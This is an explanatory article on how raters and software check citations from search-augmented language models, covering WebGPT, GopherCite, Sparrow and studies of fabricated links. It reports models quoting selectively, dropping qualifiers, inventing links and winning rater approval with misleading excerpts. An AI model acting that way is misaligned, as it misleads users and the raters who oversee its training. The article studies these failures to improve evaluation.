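# How human raters judge the sources cited by search-augmented language models

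## What there is to check when a model cites a source

A search-augmented language model retrieves documents, usually from the web, and answers with reference to them. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues point out in *Search Arena* (2025) that ordinary language models are weak on recent events and niche subjects because they rely on a fixed body of training text. Retrieval supplies newer text, and the citations let a reader check the answer. Developers also pay raters to do this checking. The raters score answers, or pick the better of two, and developers use their judgements to train later versions of the model and to measure its quality.

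How much a rater can check depends on what the developer displays. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) gives the fullest public account of such a setup, for GopherCite, a question-answering system from the AI laboratory DeepMind. Software checked that a quotation existed in the source, and raters judged, without opening the source, whether the quotation was enough to support the answer. Even when people can open the source, they may not do so.

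### How an answer gets its citations

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) gave OpenAI's language model GPT-3 a text-only web browser. At each step, the model receives a written summary containing the question, the text at its current place on the page and a record of its past actions. It replies with one command: search, follow a link, scroll, find text or quote. When the model quotes a passage, the program checks that the words are on the page and, if they are, stores the extract with the page's title and domain name. When browsing ends, the model writes its answer from the question and the stored extracts, without access to the pages, and adds numbers that point to the extracts.

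GopherCite has no browsing stage. It forwards the user's question unchanged to Google Search, shows the model long stretches of the top results, generates many candidate answers and returns the one with the highest score from a second model. Each candidate is a single string in a fixed template: a claim, a document title, a quotation. The order matters. With $q$ for the question and $c$ for the retrieved documents, the template splits the model's task into

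$$P(\text{answer}, \text{evidence} \mid q, c) = P(\text{answer} \mid q, c)\; P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{answer}, q, c).$$

The model writes the claim first and then a quotation to go with it. Menick and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not try to guarantee that the quotation reflects why the model produced the claim. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) reports a similar finding from later work on the internals of such models. Van Dort and Heuss found that a model's decision to attach a citation is separable from whether the statement came from the cited passage.

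Commercial systems follow the same broad pattern. According to Anthropic's *Web search tool* documentation, the model decides when to search, the company's servers run the search and return results, and the model writes an answer with citations. This can take several rounds of searching. OpenAI says its tool can search, open a page and find text within a page. It also notes that the model often consults more pages than it cites, so anyone who looks only at the citations may miss some of the pages it used.

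### How ratings reach the model

Raters need citations because people can find it extremely hard to evaluate claims that are technical, subjective or vague, as OpenAI explained in its announcement of WebGPT. Judging whether a reliable source supports a claim is easier and less ambiguous, which reduces noise in the ratings. Nakano and colleagues therefore did not require their contractors to research the facts independently. A claim counted as supported if a reliable reference backed it or if it was common knowledge.

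For WebGPT, Nakano and colleagues collected about 21,500 comparisons between two answers to the same question, each taking roughly ten minutes. In the full procedure, a contractor read both answers and their references, rated how trustworthy the references were, marked the level of support for each claim, and gave an overall verdict. But for most of the project, contractors could skip everything except the verdict nine times out of ten, and the researchers used only the verdict in training, merging "much better" with "better". A contractor's judgment of a particular claim and its source could therefore affect the model only through the overall verdict. Votes on public platforms are just as coarse. Miroyan and colleagues gathered about 12,000, each a user's choice between two whole answers.

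A few thousand verdicts cannot cover every answer a model might produce, so developers train a reward model, a second model that predicts human ratings. WebGPT's takes a question and an answer with its references and returns a number $r$. The researchers fitted it so that, for two answers A and B,

$$P(\text{raters prefer A to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of one point means that raters should prefer A about 73% of the time.

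Developers can use the score in two ways. In best-of-*n* selection, also called reranking, the system generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest score. With WebGPT's largest model, people preferred the top-scoring of 64 answers to a single answer 68% of the time. In reinforcement learning, training adjusts the model's weights so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. GopherCite used both methods, with a reward model trained on 33,242 rated pairs. Menick and colleagues gave that reward model only the excerpt from the document, so that it would have the same information as the human raters. Neither the raters nor the reward model could therefore take into account a qualification just outside the excerpt.

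### A link, a passage or a quotation

The simplest citation is a link. OpenAI's tool attaches a web address and a title to a place in the answer, and developers who display the results must make the citation clickable. Google's search-grounded answers similarly attach a web address to a marked stretch of text. A rater given only a link has to open the page and find the relevant lines to judge whether they support the claim. A rater who doesn't do this can judge only by the site's name, the page's title and how plausible the claim sounds.

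A retrieved passage shows raters part of the source's text. It may include a sentence or two on either side of the crucial one, depending on where the retrieval software cut the document. For one comparison system, Menick and colleagues showed raters chunks of 100 words. *Evaluating and Modeling Attribution for Cross-Lingual Question Answering* (2023) describes a rating task that uses retrieved passages and follows a framework called AIS. Raters see a question and an answer and say whether they can interpret the answer. If they can, they see the source passage and say whether the answer is attributed to it. Three raters judge each item, and two votes in favour decide the label.

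When a model cites a source by quoting it verbatim, the rater sees the passage the model selected, usually with the title of the page. This form of citation is the quickest to judge, which is partly why Menick and colleagues chose it. It also gives the model being evaluated the most control over what the rater reads.

Real products mix these forms. Anthropic's search citations include a web address, a title and up to 150 characters of the cited text, which may not be enough to check a whole claim. In an example from the company's documentation, the model's claim is that Claude Shannon was born on April 30, 1916, in Petoskey, Michigan. The excerpt, from Wikipedia, gives his dates, begins a list of his professions and breaks off in the middle of a word. It supports the date of birth, but a reader has to follow the link to check the town.

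### Four questions about one citation

"Is this citation good?" bundles together four questions, and each needs different material to answer.

| Question | Name | What a checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Does the quotation exist? | Verbatim check | The quoted words and the text of the named source |
| Does it support the claim when read alone? | Excerpt support | The claim and the excerpt |
| Does it still do so in context? | Source support | The source, read with the relevant surroundings |
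| Is the claim true? | Truth | Evidence about the world, often from beyond the source |

One invented example illustrates all four. A model answers a question about a sleeping aid with the claim "The supplement lengthens sleep by 40 minutes." It cites a web page about a study and quotes one sentence: "Participants who took the supplement slept 40 minutes longer." It does not quote the next sentence on the page: "The difference disappeared once the groups were matched for age."

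A program can check that a quotation exists by searching the cited page for the string, without understanding what the sentence means. Anthropic's *Citations* feature doesn't need this search, because software extracts the cited text from documents supplied by the developer, and the company guarantees that the pointers are valid.

A quotation can be real and still not support the claim it is cited for. When asked for the most famous building in Rennes, GopherCite named the cathedral and quoted a passage identifying it as a Roman Catholic church and a listed monument. Nothing in the passage concerned fame, and raters marked the answer as unsupported. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tests language models as checkers of legal citations. Its instructions require the model to confirm that quoted language appears on the cited page and, separately, that the page supports the specific proposition,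 since a case on the right area of law may not support the point at issue.

The sleep quotation does better than the cathedral one. Read alone, it has the right supplement, outcome and number, and most raters would probably pass it. A strict rater might object that it compares two groups without establishing what made them differ. That objection is sound, but raters won't learn to think that way from a rating form.

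The quotation does not support the claim when read in context. Suppose, still using invented figures, that people under 40 sleep seven and a half hours and older people six and a half, with or without the supplement. If five in six of those who took it were under 40, compared with one in six of those who did not, the first group averages 7 hours 20 minutes and the second 6 hours 40. Age accounts for the whole 40-minute difference. Both sentences on the page are accurate, and the quotation reproduces one of them exactly. The problem is context loss, where a passage appears to establish something else once the text around it is missing.

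Errors can also enter earlier, when the cited document summarizes other documents. *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026) compares a system that cites chunks of original PDFs with one that cites wiki pages a language model compiled from them. The paper tests whether each claim follows from what the system cited, but warns that for the wiki, this test does not show whether the page accurately reflects the PDF.

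Deployed systems often cite pages that do not fully support their claims. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) asked ten search-augmented models 11,200 questions from Stack Exchange forums, downloaded the cited pages where they could, and had a language model compare each citing sentence with its page. The judge was a small model, gpt-4o-mini, but it agreed well with human annotators on a sample. Of 761,495 citations, 30.6% failed even though they led to real, accessible pages. In most failures, the claim was absent from the page. A smaller share resembled the sleep example, in which the source contains the claim but the answer drops a critical qualifier. Requiring quotations is least likely to catch these cases, because the model can quote a passage that appears to support the claim, which it will struggle to do when the claim is absent from the page.

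Whether the claim is true is a further question. The page doesn't support the sleep claim, but it doesn't refute it, because the study may have been too small to detect an effect and a better trial might find exactly 40 minutes. Without its second sentence, the page would support the claim, on an ordinary reading, but the claim could still be false because the study was bad. WebGPT had this second problem when it was asked whether making a wish brings success. It answered that one can make a wish come true by the power of thought, which Nakano and colleagues present as a case of quoting from unreliable sources.

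Menick and colleagues compared support with truth on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out popular misconceptions. Raters who saw GopherCite's answers with their quotations judged 59.3% of the answers both plausible and supported. When raters judged the answers alone, with reference answers to guide them, they found 22.2% truthful and informative. Some of that gap comes from answers that misuse accurate sources. One answer claimed that firemen burn down houses that contain controversial books, and supported this with a quotation about the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. The quotation was genuine and described the plot correctly, but anyone who read the page as an account of a novel would have seen that it had no bearing on real firemen.

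## Whether the quoted sentence exists

The verbatim check can be stated exactly. Take the quotation $q$, the text of the named page $p$ and a rule $N$ for removing differences that don't matter. The quotation passes when

$$N(q)\ \text{is an unbroken run of characters in}\ N(p).$$

In one of GopherCite's checks, Menick and colleagues ignored only differences in capitalization. A looser rule might also ignore extra spaces and the shape of quotation marks, which often change when software extracts text from a web page. Ignoring all punctuation would go too far, because "1.5 mg" and "15 mg" would then match.

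Software is better than people at checking whether a quoted sentence appears in the source. It can search a long page almost instantly, and it detects a single changed word every time. A person reading for meaning can easily miss that word, and an invented quotation may read as fluently as a real one. A rater who sees only the excerpt can't do the check.

### How GopherCite kept its quotations exact

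GopherCite's template puts the claim, the page title and the quotation between different pairs of marks, so software can detect which part the model is writing. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after scoring every token in its vocabulary. In constrained sampling, software blocks the tokens that would break a rule, and the model samples from the rest.

The rules change as the answer progresses:

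1. Inside the claim, the model can write anything.
2. After the claim, it must open a title and copy exactly the title of one of the documents it has been given.
3. After the title, it must open a quotation. The first token must occur in those documents, and each later token must continue the same passage or close the quotation.
4. After the quotation, the model can write freely again or start another claim.

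Suppose the page reads "slept 40 minutes longer" and the model has copied the first three words. It can now write "longer" or stop. It can't write "more", even if it gives that word the highest score, unless "more" follows the same three words elsewhere in the documents.

Software then separates the claim from the evidence in the finished string so that an interface can display each in its own box. During reinforcement learning, Menick and colleagues also penalised answers with a malformed template, a title that matched none of the documents or a quotation that didn't match its source. They needed this second check because their constrained sampling was an unfinished prototype. The reward model could not have replaced the check because its input did not include the page, so an invented sentence that fitted the claim might have received a high score.

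Training alone did not make the quotations reliable. After brief fine-tuning on answers that raters had approved, the largest model quoted perfectly about 75% of the time on held-out data without the constraint. The other quarter were not necessarily fabrications, since even a dropped comma makes a quotation imperfect. Before fine-tuning, Menick and colleagues prompted the model with a few examples and found it hard to get exact quotations, especially long ones.

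Exact copying doesn't make a quotation useful. Menick and colleagues tested two untuned baselines on questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Both baselines quoted real text, but raters judged fewer than half of each one's results plausible and supported. In the first, the model wrote an answer and then a quotation under constrained sampling, and 20.7% of the results passed. In the second, the model wrote only the answer and software picked the most similar sentences from the source, and 42.1% passed. The prompts also differed, so the choice of quotation may not explain the whole gap.

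Menick and colleagues describe the split between the software's task and the raters' as "one mechanical and one human". They warned raters that the answer might be false or even a deliberate lie, but told them that the evidence was "always a legitimate quotation" from Wikipedia, so raters did not have to check that it existed. They also asked raters to assume that Wikipedia was correct and to use no outside tools, and the interface did not show the page's address.

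### Quotations that a simple search misjudges

An ellipsis can make an honest quotation fail a search for its exact text. One of the examples that Menick and colleagues wrote for GopherCite's prompt attributes "The balance sheet [...] best demonstrates the basic accounting equation" to an accounting page. The words before the ellipsis come from one sentence and the rest from a later one that begins "This statement". The join is fair because "This statement" refers to the balance sheet, but software can confirm the wording only by splitting the quotation at the ellipsis and searching for each piece.

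That method also accepts misleading joins. A model could quote the page in the invented sleep example like this: "Participants who took the supplement slept 40 minutes longer [...] once the groups were matched for age." Both pieces are on the page, in that order, but the ellipsis replaces "The difference disappeared", so the quotation reverses the finding. Someone has to read the omitted words to notice the error.

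A quotation can also stop too early. If a page says that a drug works "but only in children", a model can quote the sentence up to the word "works" and pass the verbatim check. GopherCite's rules allowed this because the model could end a quotation after any token. A system that quotes whole sentences prevents this, though it can still leave out a qualification in the next sentence. In both cases the check is right to pass the quotation, since the words are on the page, but it doesn't detect the missing qualification.

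When a page changes, whether a checker finds the quoted sentence depends on which copy they search. They can search the text the model retrieved to see whether it copied accurately, or the live page to see whether a reader can find the words today. The two can differ even when the model first answers, because OpenAI lets developers restrict its search tool to cached or indexed pages. A developer who wants to tell a revised page from an invented quotation therefore has to keep the text the model read.

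A paraphrase in quotation marks should fail the verbatim check even if it is accurate, because quotation marks indicate the source's exact words. The page may still support the claim when the quotation fails.

A checker that searches only the named page will reject a real quotation given under the wrong title, but one that searches a whole collection will accept it. GopherCite's published sampling rules required the title to match one of the documents given to the model and the quotation to come from those documents, but didn't require both to come from the same document. The finished system avoided this problem by writing each candidate answer from a single document.

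### How newer systems secure exact wording

The most dependable way to ensure that a quoted sentence exists is to have software copy it from the source instead of having the model write it. The programmer Simon Willison credits Matt Yeung with this pattern, which is called Deterministic Quoting. Anthropic's *Citations* feature uses it. According to Anthropic, software divides a document into sentences, the model outputs a pointer to one or more of them, and software turns the pointer into the cited text. In the company's example, the document reads "The grass is green. The sky is blue." To support a claim about the grass, the citation points to the first 20 characters, and software fills in the first sentence.

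This also deals with misattribution, because the same pointer identifies both the document and the passage. But Anthropic's guarantee covers only the cited text, as it appears in the copy that the developer supplied, which may differ from the current web page. If the model puts words in quotation marks within its own answer, it generates them like the rest of the answer. The feature also doesn't ensure that every claim has a citation, and Anthropic tells developers who extract data from documents to check that each value has at least one.

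Anthropic's web search tool provides only a short excerpt to check. The tools from OpenAI, Google and xAI link to web pages without quoting them, so there is no quotation to check verbatim.

Researchers have also tried training models to quote from memory. Zhang, Marone and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable by Design*, introduced Quote-Tuning, which rewards a model for reproducing text from a trusted collection $C$, in their case Wikipedia. Their measure, the QUIP score, looks at every run of 25 consecutive characters in an answer $x$:

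$$\text{QUIP}_C(x) = \frac{\text{number of 25-character runs in } x \text{ that occur in } C}{\text{number of 25-character runs in } x}.$$

The model writes several answers to each question, and software ranks them by this score. The model is then trained, without human ratings, to favour the higher-scoring of two answers of similar length.

Quote-Tuning raised the average score of one version of Meta's Llama 2 from 34.9% to 54.5% on a set of questions that people had typed into Google. Picking the highest-scoring of 32 answers from the original model reached 50.4%. The extra quoting sometimes came with a better answer. When asked who had won the most NBA Most Valuable Player awards, the original model named LeBron James, while the tuned model correctly named Kareem Abdul-Jabbar, in wording that drew heavily on Wikipedia.

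A high QUIP score is still much weaker evidence than a passed verbatim check. It shows that pieces of an answer occur somewhere in Wikipedia, without identifying the page or requiring the pieces to come from the same one. The score can also stay high after a small change that reverses the meaning. For example, inserting the word "not" into a 300-character answer copied entirely from Wikipedia can cause mismatches only in the runs that overlap the insertion, so the score stays at about 90%.

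### Invented and dead links

Much recent measurement concerns links, which software can test without knowing what the page should contain. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, requested the web addresses cited by ten models and research agents from 2024 and 2025. When an address returned an error or failed to connect, they searched for it in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. They classed the address as stale if it had an archived copy, meaning that the page once existed, and as hallucinated if it had none.

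Depending on the system, between 5% and 18% of links did not work, and between 3% and 13% had no archive record. The highest rates came from Google's deep research agent, which searches in many steps and writes a long report. It produced about 113 links per question, and 13.3% of them had no archive record. OpenAI's equivalent produced about 41, of which 3.5% had none, so a long list of links need not contain many invented ones. Every dead link from four of OpenAI's ordinary search models lacked an archive record, so none counted as stale. Rao and colleagues think this may mean that the models were composing addresses instead of copying them from search results, but they could not inspect the systems to confirm it.

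The figures for invented links are approximate. The archive is incomplete, so a real page counts as hallucinated if it has disappeared and was never archived. Rao and colleagues nevertheless call their estimates conservative, partly because they excluded pages that blocked their software. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) lists other link-check failures, caused by timeouts and limits on the number of requests. In one logged error, the software tried to open an academic reference as if it were a web address.

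Dead links are fairly easy to remove. Rao and colleagues gave three models a link-checking tool and let them correct their own citations on 435 questions. The share of links the tool classed as dead fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Access to the tool was not enough for a smaller model, GPT-5 nano, which ran the checks but kept proposing addresses the tool had already flagged.

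A working link shows only that the cited page exists. Rao and colleagues treat fabricated snippets, where the quoted text does not appear on the cited page, as a separate failure and exclude them from their rates. The low rates after correction therefore don't measure how often models invent quotations. Seo and colleagues also found that many citations to real pages fail to support the claim.

### What is left for a person to check

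If software has copied the excerpt from the source, a rater can go straight to judging whether it supports the claim. Otherwise, someone has to open the link, confirm that it leads to the page the answer names, and search for the quotation. Searching for a short, distinctive phrase works better than searching for the full sentence, because a line break or a different style of apostrophe can make an exact search fail. If the quotation contains an ellipsis, that person also has to read the omitted text.

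If the quoted words are missing from the page, an archived copy from around the time of the answer may show that the page has changed. Without one, the rater knows only that the quotation is not there now. Paywalls and blocked pages cause similar uncertainty. After correction, Rao and colleagues' tool still could not classify 10–20% of the links. When they opened a sample of 600 unclassified links in an automated browser, 89% were live, or blocked to software but otherwise accessible. A rater should mark such a citation as unchecked, not as invented.

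References without links take longer to check, because the rater must first find out whether the work exists. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a court sanctioned a New York attorney for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had fabricated. A search of a legal database would have shown that the cases did not exist. When a case is real, the rater must still open the judgment and look for the quoted words.

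## Whether the quoted text is enough to support the claim

Once software has confirmed that a quotation is genuine, raters judge whether it supports the claim. Their instructions must specify, for example, whether they can use their own knowledge to fill gaps in the evidence and whether one unsupported detail fails the whole answer.

### What GopherCite's raters had to decide

GopherCite's raters saw a question and two candidate answers, each next to its quotation and the title of the quoted page. Menick and colleagues hid the web address and didn't let raters use outside tools, so that they would judge the evidence on its own.

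Raters could tick two boxes for each answer. "Plausible" meant that the answer would be a reasonable reply in a conversation, which excluded anything incoherent or off topic. "Supported" meant that the evidence was "sufficient to convince you that the whole answer is true". Raters had to leave this second box empty if they needed more information or knew that the answer was false. They could use the page title as well as the quotation to decide whether the evidence was relevant.

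This rule is demanding because the whole answer fails if a single detail in it is missing from the quotation. Raters can use their own knowledge against a claim they know is false, but not to make up for weak evidence for a claim they know is true.

The rater then chose the better answer and explained the choice in at least seven words. An answer with both ticks beat an answer without them. If the two answers tied on ticks, the instructions suggested favouring helpful answers, natural English and answers that "make you read less", for example by giving shorter evidence. Short evidence saves time but can leave out useful context. Suppose two answers make the same claim about a drug. One quotes a single sentence, and the other also quotes the next, which says that the trial lasted only a week. If a rater ticks both boxes for both answers, the preference for less reading favours the answer without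 the caveat.

Menick and colleagues used a crowdsourcing platform to recruit raters in the UK who had English as a first language and at least an undergraduate degree. In the first round, 100 of them rated 20 comparisons that the researchers had already rated, and 24 qualified for the permanent pool. To qualify, a rater had to agree with the researchers at least 85% of the time on plausibility, on support and on the preferred answer, excluding ties. Three more rounds brought the pool to 113. These raters supplied all the human ratings used in training. For some of the final evaluations, the researchers used a wider group that only had to pass a short test of easy examples.

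Selecting raters this way makes them apply the rules as the researchers do. It can't show that the researchers interpreted the rules correctly, and the raters are likely to miss anything the researchers missed.

Three members of the pool rated each evaluation example, and the majority decided. If each rater independently reaches the right verdict with probability $p$, the majority is right with probability

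$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p).$$

If each rater is right with probability $p = 0.85$, a majority of three is right about 94% of the time. Voting removes many careless mistakes, but this calculation assumes that raters err independently. If a quotation leaves out a crucial sentence, none of the three raters sees it, and they may all make the same mistake. The wider group had six raters per example, and Menick and colleagues counted a tied vote as a failure.

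### Whether raters looked at the evidence

A rater in a hurry might pass any answer that sounds right and comes with a quotation. Menick and colleagues' baselines are a good test of this. They took 115 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google queries that human annotators answered from Wikipedia. They paired the annotators' answers with four kinds of evidence from the relevant Wikipedia page, and raters judged the results alongside GopherCite's answers.

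| Answer | Evidence | Supported and plausible |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator's | A random sentence | 3.5% |
| Annotator's | The first sentence on the page | 19.1% |
| Annotator's | The sentence closest in wording to the question and answer | 51.3% |
| Annotator's | The passage an annotator had picked | 83.5% |
| GopherCite's (best version) | The quotation GopherCite had picked | 80.0% |

The top four rows contain the same answers, so only the evidence can explain why their scores range from 3.5% to 83.5%. This range strongly suggests that the raters read the quotations and judged their content. If they had passed every correct answer, or every answer with a real quotation, the scores would have been similar.

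The random sentences occasionally passed because some Wikipedia pages are very short. First sentences passed more often because many of the questions are easy and the opening of an article often answers them. Even the annotators' passages failed about one time in six, so 100% was probably unachievable. GopherCite's best version scored close to the human result, and the margins of about six points on each figure are too wide to show which was better.

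The annotators' passages may also have benefited from being longer. They were typically whole paragraphs, which have more room for the details a strict rater wants to see, while the three weaker kinds of evidence were single sentences. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of choosing the right place on the page from the effect of showing more text.

The test is also limited because none of the baselines deliberately paired a claim with a quotation that seems sufficient until someone reads the rest of the page. A random sentence usually contains nothing about the answer, so a rater can see that it is inadequate. The results show that raters notice when support is missing from the excerpt, which is easier than noticing that the excerpt is misleading.

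### What raters passed and what they failed

Menick and colleagues printed some answers with their ratings. In one example, someone asked for the day the pubs ran dry in the poem "9-3", which celebrates a Welsh rugby club's victory over New Zealand. GopherCite answered "Saturday 17th March, 1977" and quoted a verse that contains no date. Raters marked the answer as plausible but unsupported. It was also wrong, since the match took place in October 1972, but the raters could reject it without knowing anything about rugby.

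The same strictness can lead raters to reject a correct answer. Another question asked for a town in West Yorkshire, on the River Aire, that is home to a rugby league team. GopherCite answered "Castleford" and quoted a sentence saying that the town is home to the Castleford Tigers. The quotation establishes the rugby team but not the county or the river, so raters marked the answer as unsupported. They applied the rule correctly. But Castleford is in West Yorkshire and on the Aire, and the full page probably supported the answer, because an encyclopedia article about a town would normally give both facts.

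GopherCite's claim that a cathedral is the most famous building in Rennes failed for a similar reason, because the quotation did not mention fame. It is harder to guess here whether the rest of the page supported the claim, and the rating is "unsupported" either way. A developer would want to know, because if the page did support the claim, the model only needed to quote more of it. Otherwise, it needed a different source or a different answer.

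Raters were more lenient with some other answers. GopherCite's answer to a question about what makes Swiss watches so sought after was that they "cover the entire price range", from entry-level models to luxury pieces. The quotation has almost the same wording, plus a remark that some watches have a high price that is justified "for a number of reasons". Nothing in it links the price range to the watches' appeal. GopherCite made that link by adding the word "because", and raters marked the answer as both plausible and supported. The page title was just "FH", probably the initials of the Swiss watch industry's trade federation, and the address was hidden, so few raters would have realised that the source had an interest in selling watches.

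Another answer explained why the water in a toilet bowl moves on windy days. The quoted page gives the cause as "most likely" the building's sanitary vent. GopherCite dropped those two words and stated the explanation as fact, and raters again marked the answer as supported. In both cases, raters could have seen the problem by comparing the answer with the quotation, without reading the rest of the page.

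Both questions came from Reddit, and the wider, less carefully selected group rated the answers. That might explain some of the leniency, but the selected pool made a similar mistake. When asked where wild-caught sockeye salmon comes from, GopherCite answered that it comes from the Pacific off the coast of Alaska, and quoted a seller's description of "our sockeye salmon". Raters accepted this, even though the passage is about one company's fish and the answer is about wild sockeye in general.

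These few examples can't show how common each kind of error was, but they suggest that missing facts are easier to notice than a missing link in an argument. A rater can look for a date or the name of a river. To reject the watch answer, a rater has to notice that two reasonable statements about watches don't form an explanation when combined.

Having raters mark plausibility separately revealed some failures that the support ratings didn't show. GopherCite explained that strawberries have their seeds on the outside "because strawberries are the only fruit that wear their seeds on the outside". Raters ticked "supported" because the quotation contains exactly that statement, but they left "plausible" empty because the answer only repeats the fact it was asked to explain. The watch answer doesn't explain much more, but it sounds more like an explanation.

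### How other projects set the task

For the comparison between GopherCite and people, Menick and colleagues changed the task. They chose Reddit answers that contained links and rewrote GopherCite's answers in the same style, with the claim and the quotation in one block of text. Raters could see the links but were told not to open them, so they could judge a page's reliability only from its address or title. The researchers also stopped asking whether the evidence supported the claim, because the evidence no longer appeared in a separate box. In the new instructions, they asked raters to favour "convincing" answers and, up to a point, detailed ones.

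Raters preferred GopherCite's best version 42.9% of the time. According to Menick and colleagues, they often chose an answer for its structure rather than its content. One rater found it hard to decide which answer was more credible when both gave much the same information in different words. Raters who can't check a source and don't have to judge whether it supports the claim have little to judge an answer by except how it is presented.

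Nakano and colleagues asked far more of WebGPT's contractors, who rated the trustworthiness of the references, the support for each claim, and each claim's relevance to the question. The contractors then compared the two answers on several qualities, using a five-point scale, before giving an overall verdict. The guidelines told them to give the most weight in that verdict to unsupported information, ahead of whether the answer addressed the core question, and usually the least to irrelevant material. A contractor who followed this order would generally prefer a partial answer with good references to a complete one with an unsupported claim.

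WebGPT's rules were also more lenient than GopherCite's, because they let common knowledge count as support. A contractor from Yorkshire might therefore have passed the Castleford answer even if one from Texas might not have. Allowing common knowledge keeps raters from failing answers needlessly, but it leads to some disagreement about what everybody knows.

The work took considerable skill. Prospective contractors completed a paid trial of a few hours, and most of those hired had a degree. Fifty-six people supplied the data, about half of it from five of them. To measure consistency, the researchers completed around 100 comparisons themselves and gave the same ones to every contractor. Two contractors agreed on 73% of comparisons, and a contractor and a researcher agreed on 74%. Both figures count a neutral verdict against a firm one as half an agreement. They cover preferences between answers,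 so they don't measure how often contractors agreed that a given reference supported a claim.

DeepMind gave raters a simpler task for Sparrow, a dialogue agent that can search the web. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese et al., 2022) presents Sparrow as an extension of GopherCite's method. Raters saw Sparrow's reply next to a fragment of a web page, up to 500 characters long, taken from around the snippet that Google Search returned. Sparrow wrote the search query, but software cut the fragment, so the model couldn't choose to end the evidence just before a qualification that weakened its claim, although the cut might fall there by chance. Sparrow still had some influence over what raters saw, because the full system generated several replies from different fragments and kept the one with the highest score.

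Before seeing any replies, the rater said whether the agent should search the internet. For each reply with evidence, the rater then judged whether the reply was plausible and whether the evidence supported it. The instructions described supporting evidence as evidence that "convinces you that the answer is correct". For each reply without evidence, the rater judged whether facts from the internet could support it, which let Glaese and colleagues find replies that should have had a source. GopherCite's task didn't include this question because all of its answers came with quotations.

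Raters judged 78% of the best Sparrow model's replies with evidence to be plausible and supported by that evidence, compared with 61% for a prompted model that always searched. Glaese and colleagues also tested Sparrow on GopherCite's Reddit questions, using GopherCite's own interface. Sparrow scored 54% and GopherCite 59%. GopherCite had scored 66.9% on the same test set in Menick and colleagues' evaluation. Each figure has a margin of error of about seven points, so the drop from 66.9% to 59% could be due to chance. With about 120 questions, a difference of a few points is weak evidence that one system is better than another.

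Academic evaluations use a similar task. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025) describes how human judges assessed answers at TREC, a long-running series of shared tests for search systems. A judge read one sentence of an answer and the passage it cited, then chose a label. "Full support" meant that the passage supported everything in the sentence, and "partial support" meant that it supported only some of it. GopherCite's raters could only tick a box or leave it empty, so they could not record that Castleford's quotation supported part of the answer.

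The paper also used the language model GPT-4o as a judge, with instructions that suggested asking whether it would be accurate to say "according to the citation", followed by the statement. The judge then considers what the source says, regardless of whether it is convincing. The watch example fails this test, since it would be inaccurate to say that, according to the citation, Swiss watches are sought after because they cover the entire price range.

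### Why developers show only the excerpt

The most obvious reason to have raters judge only the quoted text is that it saves time. WebGPT's comparisons took about ten minutes each, so roughly 21,500 of them took about 3,600 hours, even though contractors could read the extracts without opening the pages. If opening and reading the pages had added five minutes to each comparison, the total would have risen by about 1,800 hours.

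Ratings are also more consistent when all raters see the same evidence. If raters do their own research, one may find a page that confirms the claim while another finds a page that disputes it, and they then disagree because they found different pages. Nakano and colleagues point out that greater agreement also means developers need fewer ratings to train a model.

When Nakano and colleagues compared WebGPT's answers with popular Reddit answers, they removed WebGPT's references and hired new contractors, who had to use a search engine to check any claim that wasn't obvious to them. They considered this comparison less meaningful than the ones with references, partly because judging accuracy without references often takes expertise, even with a search engine. They also found that contractors struggled to spot subtle invented details.

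A ban on outside research also limits the test to the evidence the model supplied. A rater who looked up Castleford would find that the answer was right and might pass it. The model would then get credit for evidence the rater had found, and the next user would still see a quotation that leaves out the county and the river.

These are good arguments against asking raters to research each claim independently, but weaker ones against showing them the page the model cited. Every rater could read the same copy of that page, and the question would still be whether it supports the claim. Raters would need no more expertise than they need to read the excerpt, except where the page is technical. They would mainly have to spend more time reading, and they would disagree somewhat more about which parts of a long page matter.

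Some true claims can't be supported by a single excerpt, so a rater who follows the instructions has to fail them. Menick and colleagues give the example that no US president was ever an AI researcher. Few pages would state this directly, and proving it from other sources would mean listing the occupations of every president. They also give the example that fewer than 30% of Wikipedia's articles on plants contain the word "foam". Someone could establish that by counting, but there is probably no sentence to quote. Other claims need two or three sources and an argument that connects them, but GopherCite could offer only one quotation.

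### Answers that raters called supported but that were false

The opposite problem appears in GopherCite's TruthfulQA results, where raters found 59.3% of the answers plausible and supported but only 22.2% truthful and informative. Training the model to quote sources barely improved the second figure, which was 21.2% for Gopher, the language model DeepMind built GopherCite from. But GopherCite was truthful less often than Gopher (22.4% against 31.0%). This may be partly because TruthfulQA counts "I don't know" as truthful but uninformative, and GopherCite almost always attempted an answer, which gave it more chances to be wrong.

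When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a passage that begins by explaining that "it gives you wings" is the company's slogan. Raters marked the answer as plausible and supported, as they did the answer about firemen that relied on *Fahrenheit 451*.

Raters made both mistakes despite having the context they needed to reject the answers. The Red Bull quotation identifies the phrase as a slogan, and the quotation about the fireman appeared under the novel's title. The raters' written comments suggest they understood that the claims weren't literally true, as Menick and colleagues report.

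Raters could understand "supported" in two ways. Both answers pass if it means that the source contains something like the claim, but both fail if it means that the evidence should convince a reader that the claim is true of the real world. Taken literally, the instructions exclude both answers, because a rater who knows that an answer is false has to leave the box empty. But raters were also instructed to treat Wikipedia as correct, and the quotations closely match the answers. Raters had only one tick box for both meanings, and the examples that Menick and colleagues had used to train and check them did not include such cases.

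Raters didn't make this mistake every time. When asked what the lines on a palm mean, GopherCite answered "It means you are a heartless pig", quoting a joke article about palm reading. Raters marked the answer as neither plausible nor supported. In the article, the insult applied only to people with a very short heart line or none, so raters may have rejected the answer as too general, or they may have recognised the joke.

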